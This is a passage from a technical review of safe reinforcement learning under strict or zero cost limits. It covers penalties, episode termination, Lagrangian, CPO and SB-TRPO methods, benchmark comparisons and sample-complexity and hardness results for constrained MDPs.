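The agent also has to experience the failure. In a million tries there is a 37% chance that it never does, and then the shortcut looks profitable however large the penalty is. If p is two million, the shortcut loses 1 per try on average, but individual results vary so much that the average over a million tries is uncertain by about 2 in either direction. A larger penalty would hardly help, because it magnifies the noise along with the loss and doesn't make failures more frequent.

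Large penalties are also hard for neural networks to represent. Just inside the kernel, the cart's expected return might be 50, while half a metre closer to the wall it might be below −500,000. Training usually minimises the network's squared error, so a 1% error in the return predicted for a crash outweighs any error in the reward predicted for driving well. *CSPO* (2026) notes that large penalties can make gradient estimates noisier and the learned behaviour overly conservative.

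This caution comes partly from how the agent explores. Early in training, most ambitious attempts fail, so the agent learns from the penalties to avoid the whole region before it finds a safe way through. The penalised agents in Huang and Ontañón's strategy game had a similar problem.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, measured the trade-off in two simulated tasks by training SAC with penalties of 1 and 1,000. In one, a vehicle had to follow a winding path without leaving its lane. In the other, a quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop under a ceiling. Both target paths crossed the limit, so a safe policy had to give up some accuracy. For comparison, the table includes their own method, which uses an exact model of the system to correct unsafe actions. Each figure summarises ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

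| | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1,000 | Correction with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle: episodes without a violation | 1.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Vehicle: typical sideways error | 0.53 m | 1.11 m | 0.53 m |
| Quadrotor: episodes without a violation | 47.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Quadrotor: typical position error | 1.00 m | 1.14 m | 0.59 m |

The large penalty led to fewer violations than two algorithms that adjust the penalty automatically during training, and the quadrotor never exceeded the ceiling by more than 4 mm. But the vehicle strayed twice as far from its path as it needed to. Yun and colleagues started the quadrotor's training from a trained policy to avoid poor exploration, and about ten of the 10,000 test episodes still had a violation.

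The theorem doesn't establish whether a larger penalty would have removed those last violations. Its proof relies on the values of safe states being unaffected by the values of unsafe ones. A neural network uses shared parameters to estimate both, so a very low value for an unsafe state can distort the estimates for safe ones. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in that case.

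A trained policy can also meet situations it never encountered in training. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) therefore trains with penalties but uses the learned networks inside a planner that enforces the constraints explicitly. It proves that, given a large enough penalty and a feasible policy, there are control inputs close to the optimal policy's that satisfy the constraints.

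### Ending the episode

Engineers can end the training episode at the first violation instead of choosing a penalty. The agent then loses all the reward it could still have earned. If each step earns 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the discounted loss is up to 100. If the episode continued, the penalty would have to be larger to offset any reward the agent could collect after the violation.

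This works well when a violation makes the agent lose reward it could otherwise have earned. Yun and colleagues use it to train a backup policy that brings a system back to a known safe region. An episode ends when the system reaches that region or a failure state. Reaching the region earns a reward that shrinks with each step taken, and failing earns nothing, so the agent prefers any safe route to failure and a short safe route to a long one. When a quadrotor started near the ceiling, the learned policy recovered it in 69% of cases, compared with 36% for a hand-designed policy.

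However, this deterrent is also limited. If ending the episode loses the agent at most 100 units of reward, it can't deter a shortcut that gains 1 unit and violates the constraint less than once in a hundred tries. The deterrent weakens towards the end of an episode, when the agent has little reward left to lose.

When rewards are negative, ending the episode at a violation can encourage violations. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches its goal, a common way to encourage speed, and the trip takes 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, the trip has a return of about −63, while crashing on the first step has a return of −1. The best policy is to crash immediately unless a crash carries an additional penalty of more than about 62. Raising γ makes this worse because the agent gives more weight to later losses.

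Evidence from robots is mixed. In 2024, Chane-Sane and colleagues introduced constraints as terminations (CaT), a method for legged robots that turns constraint violations into episode terminations during training. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues tested CaT at Sony on a different task in *Constraints as Rewards* (2025). It failed to learn to make Tachyon 3, a robot with six wheeled legs that extend and retract, stand up from a random starting pose without falling.

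CaT also failed on a simulated pendulum whose angle was constrained only at the final step, probably because ending an episode at its last step takes no future reward away from the agent.

Fixed penalties did no better on Tachyon 3. Ishihara and colleagues wrote five different rewards by hand, each combining a score for the robot's pose with a penalty of 1 for falling. None of them brought the robot upright, though the team doesn't rule out that another reward could.

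Their own method drops the reward and states the whole task as constraints, such as reaching the target pose at the end and never falling. An algorithm adjusts the weight of each constraint during training. With only those two constraints, the simulated robot stood up. A version with three more constraints, on floor contact, joint speed and tilt, worked on the real robot from all 19 starting poses they tried.

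This method still ends episodes when the robot falls or when a hip joint turns faster than 2 radians per second. In simulation, the peak joint speed averaged 1.7 with the full set of constraints, compared with 8.9 without the constraints on joint speed and tilt. But the robot's body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time, even though the constraint on body contact had a limit of zero.

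## Constrained policy optimisation when the allowed cost is zero

With a fixed penalty, engineers must guess before training how much a violation should reduce the reward. Algorithms for constrained MDPs instead take a cost limit d and set the penalty weight during training. Most are either Lagrangian methods, which adjust a penalty after each policy update, or constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and its successors, which build the limit into the update itself. Researchers developed both for limits above zero, and both have problems when the limit is zero.

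### Lagrangian methods

A Lagrangian method combines the expected return J<sub>r</sub> and the expected cost J<sub>c</sub> in one objective, J<sub>r</sub> − λ(J<sub>c</sub> − d), where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. It then alternates two updates:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(\nabla J_r - \lambda \nabla J_c\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big\}$$

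The first update changes the policy's parameters θ with step size η, and the second changes the multiplier with step size α. If the limit is 25 and the average cost is 40, the multiplier rises by 15α, and the next policy update gives more weight to reducing cost. If the average cost then drops to 15, the multiplier falls by 10α, and the next policy update gives more weight to reward.

With a limit of zero, the second update becomes λ + αJ<sub>c</sub>. Costs are never negative, so the multiplier λ never falls. The table applies both limits to the same series of costs, with α = 0.01 and λ starting at zero.

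| Update | Average cost | Multiplier with limit 25 | Multiplier with limit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

As with a fixed penalty, too high a multiplier tends to make a learning agent overcautious, and when the cost limit is zero, the multiplier never comes back down. It may even keep rising, because a policy that samples from a normal distribution gives some probability to every action, which keeps the expected cost slightly above zero.

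The outcome therefore depends heavily on the starting value of λ. Wagner and colleagues note that a low value can permit unsafe behaviour, while a high one can make the agent permanently overcautious. The default is 0.001 in the widely used library described in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*. The library divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so cost starts with about 0.1% of the total weight. If λ started at 1,000, cost would start with 99.9%.

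Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried a starting value of 1,000 for the multiplier on two simple tasks. The agents satisfied the constraint, but their returns could be substantially lower. Those tasks had positive cost limits, so the multiplier could at least come down later. The OmniSafe library's documentation, *Lagrangian Methods*, also warns about starting values and step sizes. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) adds that there is little evidence on how well automatic updates of the multiplier work.

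### Making the multiplier respond faster

Even with a positive limit, the multiplier reacts late because it is a running sum of past violations. It keeps growing while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is falling fast. By the time the cost reaches the limit, the penalty is too high, so the agent becomes overcautious. The multiplier then drops, and violations return.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering, where a controller that responds only to accumulated error tends to oscillate. They replaced the update with a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) rule:

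$$\lambda = \max\big\{0,\; K_P\,(J_c - d) + K_I\, I + K_D \max(0,\, J_c - J_c^{\text{prev}})\big\}$$

I is the running sum of J<sub>c</sub> − d, kept at zero or above, and the K's are constants that engineers tune. The first term responds to the current violation, and the last responds to any increase in cost since the previous update. On simulated robots with cost limits between 25 and 200, this method damped the oscillations and reduced violations during training.

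With a limit of zero, the PID rule solves only part of the problem. Its proportional and derivative terms disappear when the cost reaches zero, so the penalty can fall, but not below K<sub>I</sub>I, and the integral I never decreases.

Later evidence for the PID rule is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID and ordinary versions, despite considerable tuning. On a simulated car task, the mean cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, while an agent with no constraint averaged 19.9. *Saute RL* proposes adding the remaining cost budget to the state the agent observes. With this method, the mean cost was 0.22, at least 99% of training episodes had no cost, and the agent earned only slightly less reward.

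*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its update rule on a more elaborate controller and reports up to 74% fewer violations than earlier methods, which leaves at least 26% of them.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the multiplier that is exactly optimal for a fixed policy. This multiplier is zero if the mean cost is below the limit and the highest permitted value if the mean cost is above it. With a limit of zero, any violation would therefore bring the maximum penalty. Their rule instead raises the multiplier gradually, and the rise can begin before the mean cost reaches the limit.

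Their guarantees don't extend to a limit of zero, though. The bound on violations assumes that some policy has a cost below the limit by a margin related to the Slater constant, but no policy can have a cost below zero. Their optimality result also requires a positive limit. In tests on the *HASARD* benchmark, where the cost budgets were 5 or 50, their agent earned more reward than a human baseline in six of 18 settings while keeping its mean cost within budget.

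### CPO and its recovery step

Achiam and colleagues designed CPO to avoid a multiplier that lags behind the policy. At each update, CPO solves a small optimisation problem from scratch. It considers only policies close to the current one, because data from the current policy says little about very different ones. This neighbourhood is called the trust region. If Δ is the change in the policy's parameters, the problem is

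$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^{\top}\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) - d + b^{\top}\Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta \le \delta$$

Here g and b are the gradients of the return and the cost. The first condition keeps the predicted cost within the limit, and the second defines the trust region, with δ setting its size. The matrix H measures how strongly a change in the parameters affects the policy's action probabilities.

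Sometimes no step in the trust region brings the predicted cost down to the limit. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces the predicted cost most:

$$\Delta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\; H^{-1} b$$

Suppose one policy update can lower the cost by at most 2. With a limit of 25, the recovery steps end once the cost falls to 27, but with a limit of zero they continue until it falls to 2. During the extra steps, the agent learns only to avoid costs, not to do the task.

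Leaving recovery does not guarantee safety either. Achiam and colleagues prove that after a normal update the expected cost is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action in place of the old one. With typical settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400ε, so even an ε of 0.01 allows the cost to exceed the limit by 14. In the experiments of 2017, CPO stayed much closer to its positive limits than this worst case.

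### A problem that CPO cannot solve

Wagner and colleagues prove that, with a cost limit of zero, CPO can settle on a safe policy that earns much less than the best safe policy. Their example is an MDP with two decisions. Suppose a robot can enter a room or stay outside, and entering earns a reward of 1. Once inside, it can move carefully or carelessly, and only the careless move causes a collision.

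Let x be the probability that the robot enters and y the probability that it is careless once inside. Ignoring discounting, the expected reward is x and the expected cost is xy. The best policy always enters and is always careful, so x = 1 and y = 0. But a policy that never enters (x = 0) also has zero cost.

Suppose the probabilities x and y both start strictly between 0 and 1. A policy with zero cost must have x = 0 or y = 0. CPO measures the distance between policies by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is infinite if the new policy never takes an action that the old one sometimes took. The trust region therefore contains no zero-cost policy, and the idealised version of CPO takes a recovery step at every update.

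A recovery step is the one that reduces cost most, so it never increases x. Making the same change to y while leaving x unchanged would reduce the cost more than also increasing x, and would stay closer to the current policy. So if the robot initially enters 30% of the time, its expected reward can never exceed 0.3, although a reward of 1 is possible without any collision.

x usually falls. If x and y both start at 0.5 and the steps are small, y approaches 0 and x approaches 1/3. If y starts at 0.9 instead, x falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. Entering the room was dangerous while the robot was still careless, so the updates made it enter less often. Later updates never reverse this, even after the robot has become careful.

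A positive limit avoids the trap. With a limit of 0.05, CPO would leave recovery once a step could bring xy down to 0.05, and could then raise x while keeping y low. A Lagrangian method can also escape in principle, because entering raises its objective, x(1 − λy), once y is below 1/λ. But if λ is 1,000, this requires the robot to be careless less than 0.1% of the time, and every further collision raises λ.

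### Reducing cost without giving up reward

Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation, or SB-TRPO, is Wagner and colleagues' alternative to the recovery step. At each update they calculate c*, the lowest cost any policy in the trust region can achieve, and require only a fraction β of that reduction:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - c^{*}\big), \quad \pi \text{ in the trust region}$$

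With β = 1, this is CPO with a zero limit. The experiments used β = 0.75, which leaves each update some freedom to improve the reward. In the example, the robot can become more careful inside the room without having to enter it less often.

The practical version computes two steps, Δ<sub>r</sub>, which increases reward as fast as possible, and Δ<sub>c</sub>, which reduces cost as fast as possible. It then mixes them:

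$$\Delta = (1-\mu)\,\Delta_r + \mu\,\Delta_c,$$

with μ just large enough to achieve the required cost reduction. Suppose Δ<sub>c</sub> lowers the cost by 2 and Δ<sub>r</sub> raises it by 1. With β = 0.75, the mixture has to lower the cost by 1.5, so μ is 5/6. If Δ<sub>r</sub> had no effect on cost, a μ of 0.75 would be enough.

Wagner and colleagues prove that with exact updates, finitely many states and actions, and β below 1, the cost converges to the lowest possible value and the reward to the best available at that cost, in the limit of infinitely many updates. A policy that starts with some probability of a violation still has some after any finite number of updates, because reducing that probability to zero would make the KL divergence infinite.

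The practical version has a weaker guarantee. If the gradients are exact and the step is small enough, the cost falls, and the reward doesn't fall provided that the cost-reducing step doesn't work against it. But the algorithm has to estimate both gradients from a limited number of episodes. It also can't target an arbitrary positive cost limit, so it doesn't suit a task with a nonzero budget, such as one for fuel.

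### Violations too rare to learn from

Both families estimate the cost gradient from sampled episodes. If none of the episodes contains a violation, the estimated cost is zero, and in the simplest estimator its gradient is zero too. A policy that rarely violates the constraint therefore gives the algorithm almost no information about how to reduce violations further.

Suppose a policy has one violation in 10,000 episodes, and each update uses 20 episodes, which is about the number in SB-TRPO's navigation tests. The chance that an update includes any violation is

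$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{20} \approx 0.2\%.$$

A training run of 1,000 updates would have about two violations on average, and a 14% chance of having none. As with a fixed penalty, a larger multiplier would not help in the 99.8% of updates without a violation. When a violation does occur, the average cost of the 20 episodes is 0.05, or 500 times the true value. The estimate is correct on average, but it is almost always too low and occasionally far too high.

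Between violations, updates optimise only reward, which can make the policy less safe again. Wagner and colleagues saw this in a task where a car drives in a circle between two boundaries. Policies that had reached near-zero cost sometimes temporarily resumed crossing the boundaries, because the updates contained no information about how close the car was to them.

A learned cost critic can estimate costs even when the current episodes incur none, but it has to learn from the rare events that do incur them. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) found that on navigation tasks with few obstacles, the critic underestimated costs early in training, which led to violations. It identifies this bias, rather than the exploration method, as the main bottleneck when costs are sparse.

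*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) describes an extreme case with two actions and a cost budget of zero. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1. The agent trains on a learned model whose data included no violations, so the model predicts zero cost for both actions. Real violations keep raising the multiplier on cost, but the policy update applies it to the predicted cost, which is zero. The multiplier therefore grows without bound while the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action.

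One remedy is to spread the cost over more steps. In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues increased the cost by a learned estimate of the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state, so that near misses counted too. This generally improved compliance with the limit.

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) does something similar with recorded data. It cuts off each unsafe recording at the first violation and divides the cost among the steps leading up to it. The total cost of each recording stays the same, so the best policy does too. Both methods need violations to learn from, and an agent that is already nearly safe seldom commits them.

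### Eleven algorithms with a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms on seven tasks from *Safety Gymnasium*. In the Goal tasks a robot drives to a series of targets, and in the Push tasks it pushes a box to a target. In both, it incurs a cost when it touches a randomly placed hazard. In the Circle task, it earns the most reward by driving fast around a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. The two Velocity tasks reward a simulated hopper and swimmer for moving forward but set a speed limit. For the navigation tasks, they used the versions with the most hazards and two simple robots, Point and Car.

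Papers usually report the average reward and average cost per episode on this benchmark, with a customary cost limit of 25. These averages do not show how often the agent completes an episode without a violation, so Wagner and colleagues added two measures. Safety probability is the share of episodes without any violation. Safe reward is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

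Each algorithm trained for 20 million steps with five random seeds, and the ten comparison algorithms had a cost limit of zero. The table gives the safety probability followed by the safe reward. PPO and TRPO are standard policy-gradient algorithms that limit how much the policy can change per update. P3O raises its multiplier steadily to a fixed maximum.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | P3O |
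|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 86%, 7.5 | 81%, 11 | 94%, 7.1 |
| Point Push | 79%, 0.33 | 77%, −1.2 | 59%, −0.29 | 78%, −0.49 | 78%, 0.23 |
| Car Push | 71%, 0.38 | 93%, −1.3 | 65%, −0.13 | 89%, −0.19 | 76%, 0.29 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 47%, 1.3 | 79%, 0.09 | 64%, −0.02 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 1.4 | 82%, −0.73 | 45%, 1.2 | 75%, 0.23 | 52%, 0.36 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 58%, 510 | 60%, 72 | 98%, 110 |
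| Swimmer Velocity | 98%, 48 | 99%, −3.8 | 57%, 18 | 33%, 1.3 | 88%, 94 |

CPO behaved much as expected from the example with the room. On Point Goal, it completed 86% of episodes without a violation, but its reward was negative. A robot that stood still would have earned more, about zero, because the reward depends on movement towards the target, and it would have violated nothing unless it started in a hazard. In video recordings of Car Goal, CPO avoided the area with the targets and hazards, and on Car Circle it moved back and forth near the centre.

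Wagner and colleagues also measured the angle between each policy update and the direction that would most increase reward. For CPO, most angles were around 90 degrees or more, so most updates left the reward unchanged or reduced it. They take this as a sign that CPO spent considerable time in recovery. SB-TRPO's angles on Car Circle were mostly between 60 and 70 degrees.

PPO-Lagrangian collected almost as much safe reward as SB-TRPO on Point Goal but finished only 47% of episodes without a violation. Among the six algorithms not in the table, CUP and FOCOPS were even less safe on the Goal tasks, with 15% to 34% of episodes free of violations. PCPO and C-TRPO, which are both related to CPO, and the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian had negative safe rewards on all four Push and Goal tasks, and the Lagrangian method RCPO did on three of the four.

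SB-TRPO was the only one of the eleven algorithms with a positive safe reward and at least 60% of episodes free of violations on every task. That is an improvement, but it is far from satisfying a hard constraint. On Point Goal, 32% of its episodes had a violation. Its mean cost there was 18, which would have been within the benchmark's usual limit, even though the episodes with violations must have averaged about 56. On the four Push and Goal tasks, no algorithm kept more than 93% of episodes free of violations, and the one that reached 93% earned a negative reward.

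The comparison may favour SB-TRPO somewhat. Its β was tuned over values between 0.6 and 0.9, while the other algorithms ran with SafePO's default settings, apart from the cost limit. PPO- and TRPO-Lagrangian therefore started with a multiplier of 0.001, and the starting value matters a great deal in this setting. A better one might have improved their results. Tuning would not obviously have helped CPO, which has no starting multiplier.

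SB-TRPO's β also controls a tradeoff between safety and reward, which was nearly linear. Higher values made the agent safer but reduced its reward. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse costs and noisy gradients, which affect all the algorithms, and recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

### Raising the limit to 15

To give the older algorithms some slack, Wagner and colleagues repeated some of the tests with a cost limit of 15, even though the real requirement is zero. A limit of 15 is still stricter than the customary 25. The table again gives the safety probability followed by the safe reward.

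| | Point Goal, limit 0 | Point Goal, limit 15 | Swimmer, limit 0 | Swimmer, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 86%, −1.3 | 69%, 0.29 | 99%, −3.8 | 0.1%, 0.001 |
| C-TRPO | 88%, −2.2 | 66%, 1.2 | 97%, −18 | 0.9%, 0.05 |
| RCPO | 85%, −0.01 | 71%, 1.0 | 67%, 7.0 | 0%, 0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79%, 0.09 | 82%, −0.18 | 33%, 1.3 | 0%, 0 |

On Point Goal, the slack helped three of the four methods learn the task. RCPO and C-TRPO came fairly close to SB-TRPO, which completed 68% of episodes without a violation and had a safe reward of 1.6. On Swimmer, almost every episode contained a violation when the slack was allowed. A swimmer that breaks the speed limit on 15 of its 1,000 steps in every episode meets the cost limit exactly but never completes an episode without a violation.

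Wagner and colleagues conclude that a looser limit can greatly reduce safety without a matching gain in reward. This is clearly true for the swimmer but less so for Car Circle, where C-TRPO's safe reward rose from 0.54 to 11 while its share of episodes without a violation fell from 97% to 69%.

The estimated cost that agents need to incur to make progress is about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on Point Push, and well below 1 on the Velocity and Circle tasks. An engineer could therefore get reasonable results with a positive cost limit, but would have to find a different limit for each task, and the limit would be based on what the algorithm needs rather than what the application can tolerate.

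### Multipliers that vary by state

A single multiplier gives cost the same weight in every state. A multiplier high enough to keep a robot out of hazards may make the robot too cautious in open space. A constraint that must hold from every state therefore needs a separate multiplier for each state. A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so researchers train a neural network that takes the state s and outputs a multiplier λ(s).

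Early multiplier networks oscillated even more than methods with a single multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. First, because the network generalises, raising the multiplier in a dangerous state also raises it in safe states nearby. Second, when the agent stops visiting a dangerous state, the network can lose the penalty that kept the agent away.

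Their method, ALaM, changes how both the policy and the multiplier learn. Let F(s) be the discounted number of violations the current policy will commit from state s onwards. The policy pays λ(s)F(s) plus a quadratic penalty, (ρ/2)F(s)², which responds to a violation immediately, before the multiplier has caught up. ALaM then calculates a target for the multiplier in each sampled state,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\big\{0,\; \lambda(s) + \rho F(s)\big\},$$

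and trains the network to reproduce these targets, as in ordinary supervised learning. Earlier methods adjusted the network's weights directly along the gradient of the violation, which changes the multipliers by the wrong amounts.

Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM on eight *Safety Gymnasium* tasks, with 4 million steps and five seeds each. It had the best overall combination of return and cost among eight algorithms, and it trained much more steadily than the earlier multiplier network. The PID version and another stabilised method also oscillated less than the basic methods, but often earned lower returns.

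The region of high learned multipliers around an obstacle also grew with the robot's speed, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake. The earlier network rated almost everywhere as dangerous at high speed. ALaM's multipliers therefore contain some of the information in a reachability value, but the boundary of the high-multiplier region is not guaranteed to be in the right place.

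State-dependent multipliers do not solve the problem of a zero limit. F(s) is never negative, so the multiplier in each state can still only rise. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues relaxed the constraint from F(s) ≤ 0 to F(s) ≤ 0.1 to prevent overcautious policies. With their discount factor of 0.99, a state with a 10% chance of an immediate violation meets the relaxed constraint, and so does one from which a single violation is certain 230 steps later. Their convergence proof also assumes that the return is a concave function of the policy and the violations are a convex one, which is not generally true for neural networks. They report average costs and not the share of episodes without a violation, so it is unclear how often ALaM's policies avoided violations entirely.

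## How much data and computation strict constraints require

The algorithms that did badly with a cost limit of zero may have been unsuited to it, but a strict constraint can also make a problem harder for every possible algorithm. Theorists have quantified this added difficulty by proving how many samples or computing steps a solution needs, mostly for MDPs with finitely many states and actions.

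### The price of an exact limit

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) considers an agent that learns over many episodes of H steps each. There are S states and A actions, every reward and cost lies between 0 and 1, and the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. It must find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible, subject to a limit d on the expected total cost.

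If the policy may also exceed the cost limit by up to ε, the agent needs about

$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, it needs about

$$\frac{S A H^5}{\varepsilon^2 \zeta^2}.$$

Both formulas leave out constant factors and logarithms. The symbol ζ (zeta) stands for the Slater constant, the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost any policy can reach:

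$$\zeta = d - \min_{\pi} J_c(\pi)$$

If the limit is 25 and the most careful policy has an expected cost of 15, ζ is 10.

An agent without any constraint also needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, so a constraint that tolerates small violations requires essentially no additional data. Exact compliance multiplies the number of episodes by H²/ζ². The table shows the results for 100 states, 10 actions, a horizon of 100 steps and ε = 1. Because the formulas omit constants, the ratios are more meaningful than the totals.

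| Requirement | Slater constant | Episodes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small violation allowed | any | 10<sup>9</sup> | 1 |
| No violation | 10 | 10<sup>11</sup> | 100 |
| No violation | 1 | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10,000 |

The additional factor comes from a safety margin. The agent has only estimates of the expected cost, so it aims for a lower limit, d − Δ, to keep estimation errors from pushing the true cost above d. This sacrifices some reward. One way to lower the cost by Δ is to follow the most careful policy in a share Δ/ζ of episodes, and each of those episodes may lose up to H in reward, so the loss is at most HΔ/ζ. To keep it below ε/2, the agent can afford a margin of only

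$$\Delta = \frac{\varepsilon\,\zeta}{2H}.$$

In the example, the tolerable error is 0.05 if ζ is 10 and 0.005 if ζ is 1. An agent that may exceed the limit slightly can tolerate an error of about 0.5. Estimation errors shrink with the square root of the number of episodes, so making the error ten times smaller requires 100 times as much data.

No algorithm can avoid this. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, had already proved a matching lower bound for discounted problems, where 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the horizon. Their agent has a simulator that samples a next state for any state and action it chooses. Liu and colleagues extended the upper bounds to an agent that must go through whole episodes and can't jump to a state of its choice. The lower bound also applies in their setting, because an agent with the simulator could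 use it to generate the episodes.

The same pattern appears in tasks without episodes, where the agent maximises its long-run average reward. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) finds that exact compliance multiplies the data required by 1/ζ², with ζ now measured per step. A slack of 0.1 per step is a slack of 10 over 100 steps, and both formulas give a factor of 100. The increase in data therefore depends on the slack relative to the length of the task.

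Problems with several constraints may require more data. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives upper bounds on the data needed. These bounds grow in proportion to the number of constraints if small violations are allowed, and with the cube of that number if they are not. Going from one constraint to ten would multiply the bound by 10 in the first case and by 1,000 in the second, although a better algorithm might need less data.

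### Expected costs and a limit of zero

In these results, "no violation" means only that the expected cost stays within the limit, so individual episodes can still exceed it. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues also returns a mixture, which uses a randomly chosen policy from training. Some of these policies may exceed the limit even in expectation, as long as the average over all of them doesn't.

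The formula gives no answer for a limit of zero, because no policy can go below zero and ζ is therefore zero too. Liu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming a positive limit. The formula already gives very large values for limits just above zero, because ζ can't be larger than the limit. If the agent is allowed one collision per thousand episodes, ζ is at most 0.001, and with a horizon of 100 the additional factor is at least ten billion.

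A constraint with a limit of zero may still be learnable, but not by estimating costs and keeping a margin, since there is no room for a margin. The agent instead has to know which outcomes are possible at all. Trial and error can't establish this, because a small enough failure rate can go unnoticed in any number of tries.

The difficulty disappears if the agent knows in advance which states can follow each action. It can then rule out every action that might lead to a violation, without knowing how likely the violation is. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) studies problems in which an adversary can alter the transition probabilities. It shows that an agent that knows the possible next states can meet the constraint on every path, whatever the adversary does, and keep the same guarantee on its reward.

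### Limits on the probability of a violation

A chance constraint lies between these cases. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, require the total discounted cost of an episode to stay within a budget with probability at least 1 − δ. With a simulator like that of Vaswani and colleagues, their agent needs about

$$S A \left(\frac{L^3}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{L}{\rho^2}\right)$$

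samples, where L is 1/(1 − γ), the counterpart of the horizon, and ρ is a margin on the probability. The agent has to do almost as well as the best policy whose violation probability is at most δ − ρ.

The first term is the number of samples needed to learn to earn reward. The constraint adds a second term, whereas exact compliance with an expected-cost limit multiplied the first. With L = 100 (γ = 0.99), ε = 1 and ρ = 0.01, each term equals a million samples per state and action, so the constraint only doubles the data required. But ρ can't be larger than δ, the permitted violation probability. If δ is one in a million, the second term is at least 10<sup>14</sup>, a hundred million times the first.

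Lu and Yi prove a lower bound that matches this formula up to logarithmic factors. They also warn against comparing their safety term directly with those for expected costs, because the margins differ. Their agent is compared only with policies that keep a margin, whereas the agent of Liu and colleagues is compared with the best policy that satisfies the constraint, which may use up the whole limit. This may partly explain why the sum looks smaller than the product.

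Lu and Yi's method tracks how much of the budget remains. For each state and remaining budget, it computes the probability of running out, using the most pessimistic transition probabilities that fit the data. One set of samples is then enough to check any number of candidate policies. Their formula covers only samples, not computation. They assume that a planner can find the best policy once the data are collected, but they don't claim that any planner can do so quickly.

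### Budgets that may never be exceeded

Planning can be hard even for an agent that knows every transition probability. McMahan and Zhu prove this for budgets that the running total of cost may never exceed, using a classic puzzle called the knapsack problem. Suppose a delivery van has 10 litres of fuel and a choice of three jobs:

| Job | Profit | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| A | €66 | 6 litres |
| B | €50 | 5 litres |
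| C | €50 | 5 litres |

Job A earns the most per litre, but taking it leaves too little fuel for either B or C, so the van makes €66. The best choice is B and C, which together earn €100. As an MDP, the problem has a single state, one step per job and two actions, accept or decline. The profit is the reward, the fuel used is the cost and the fuel in the tank is the budget.

With three jobs, a computer can try all eight combinations, but with 50 there are about 10<sup>15</sup>. Any knapsack problem can be written as an MDP in this way, so a fast method for such MDPs would also solve the knapsack problem quickly. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Planning under a strict budget is therefore NP-hard even with one state, two actions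 and no randomness.

The achievable reward can also jump when the budget changes slightly. With 9.9 litres in the tank, 1% less than before, B and C no longer fit together, and the van's maximum profit falls by 34% to €66.

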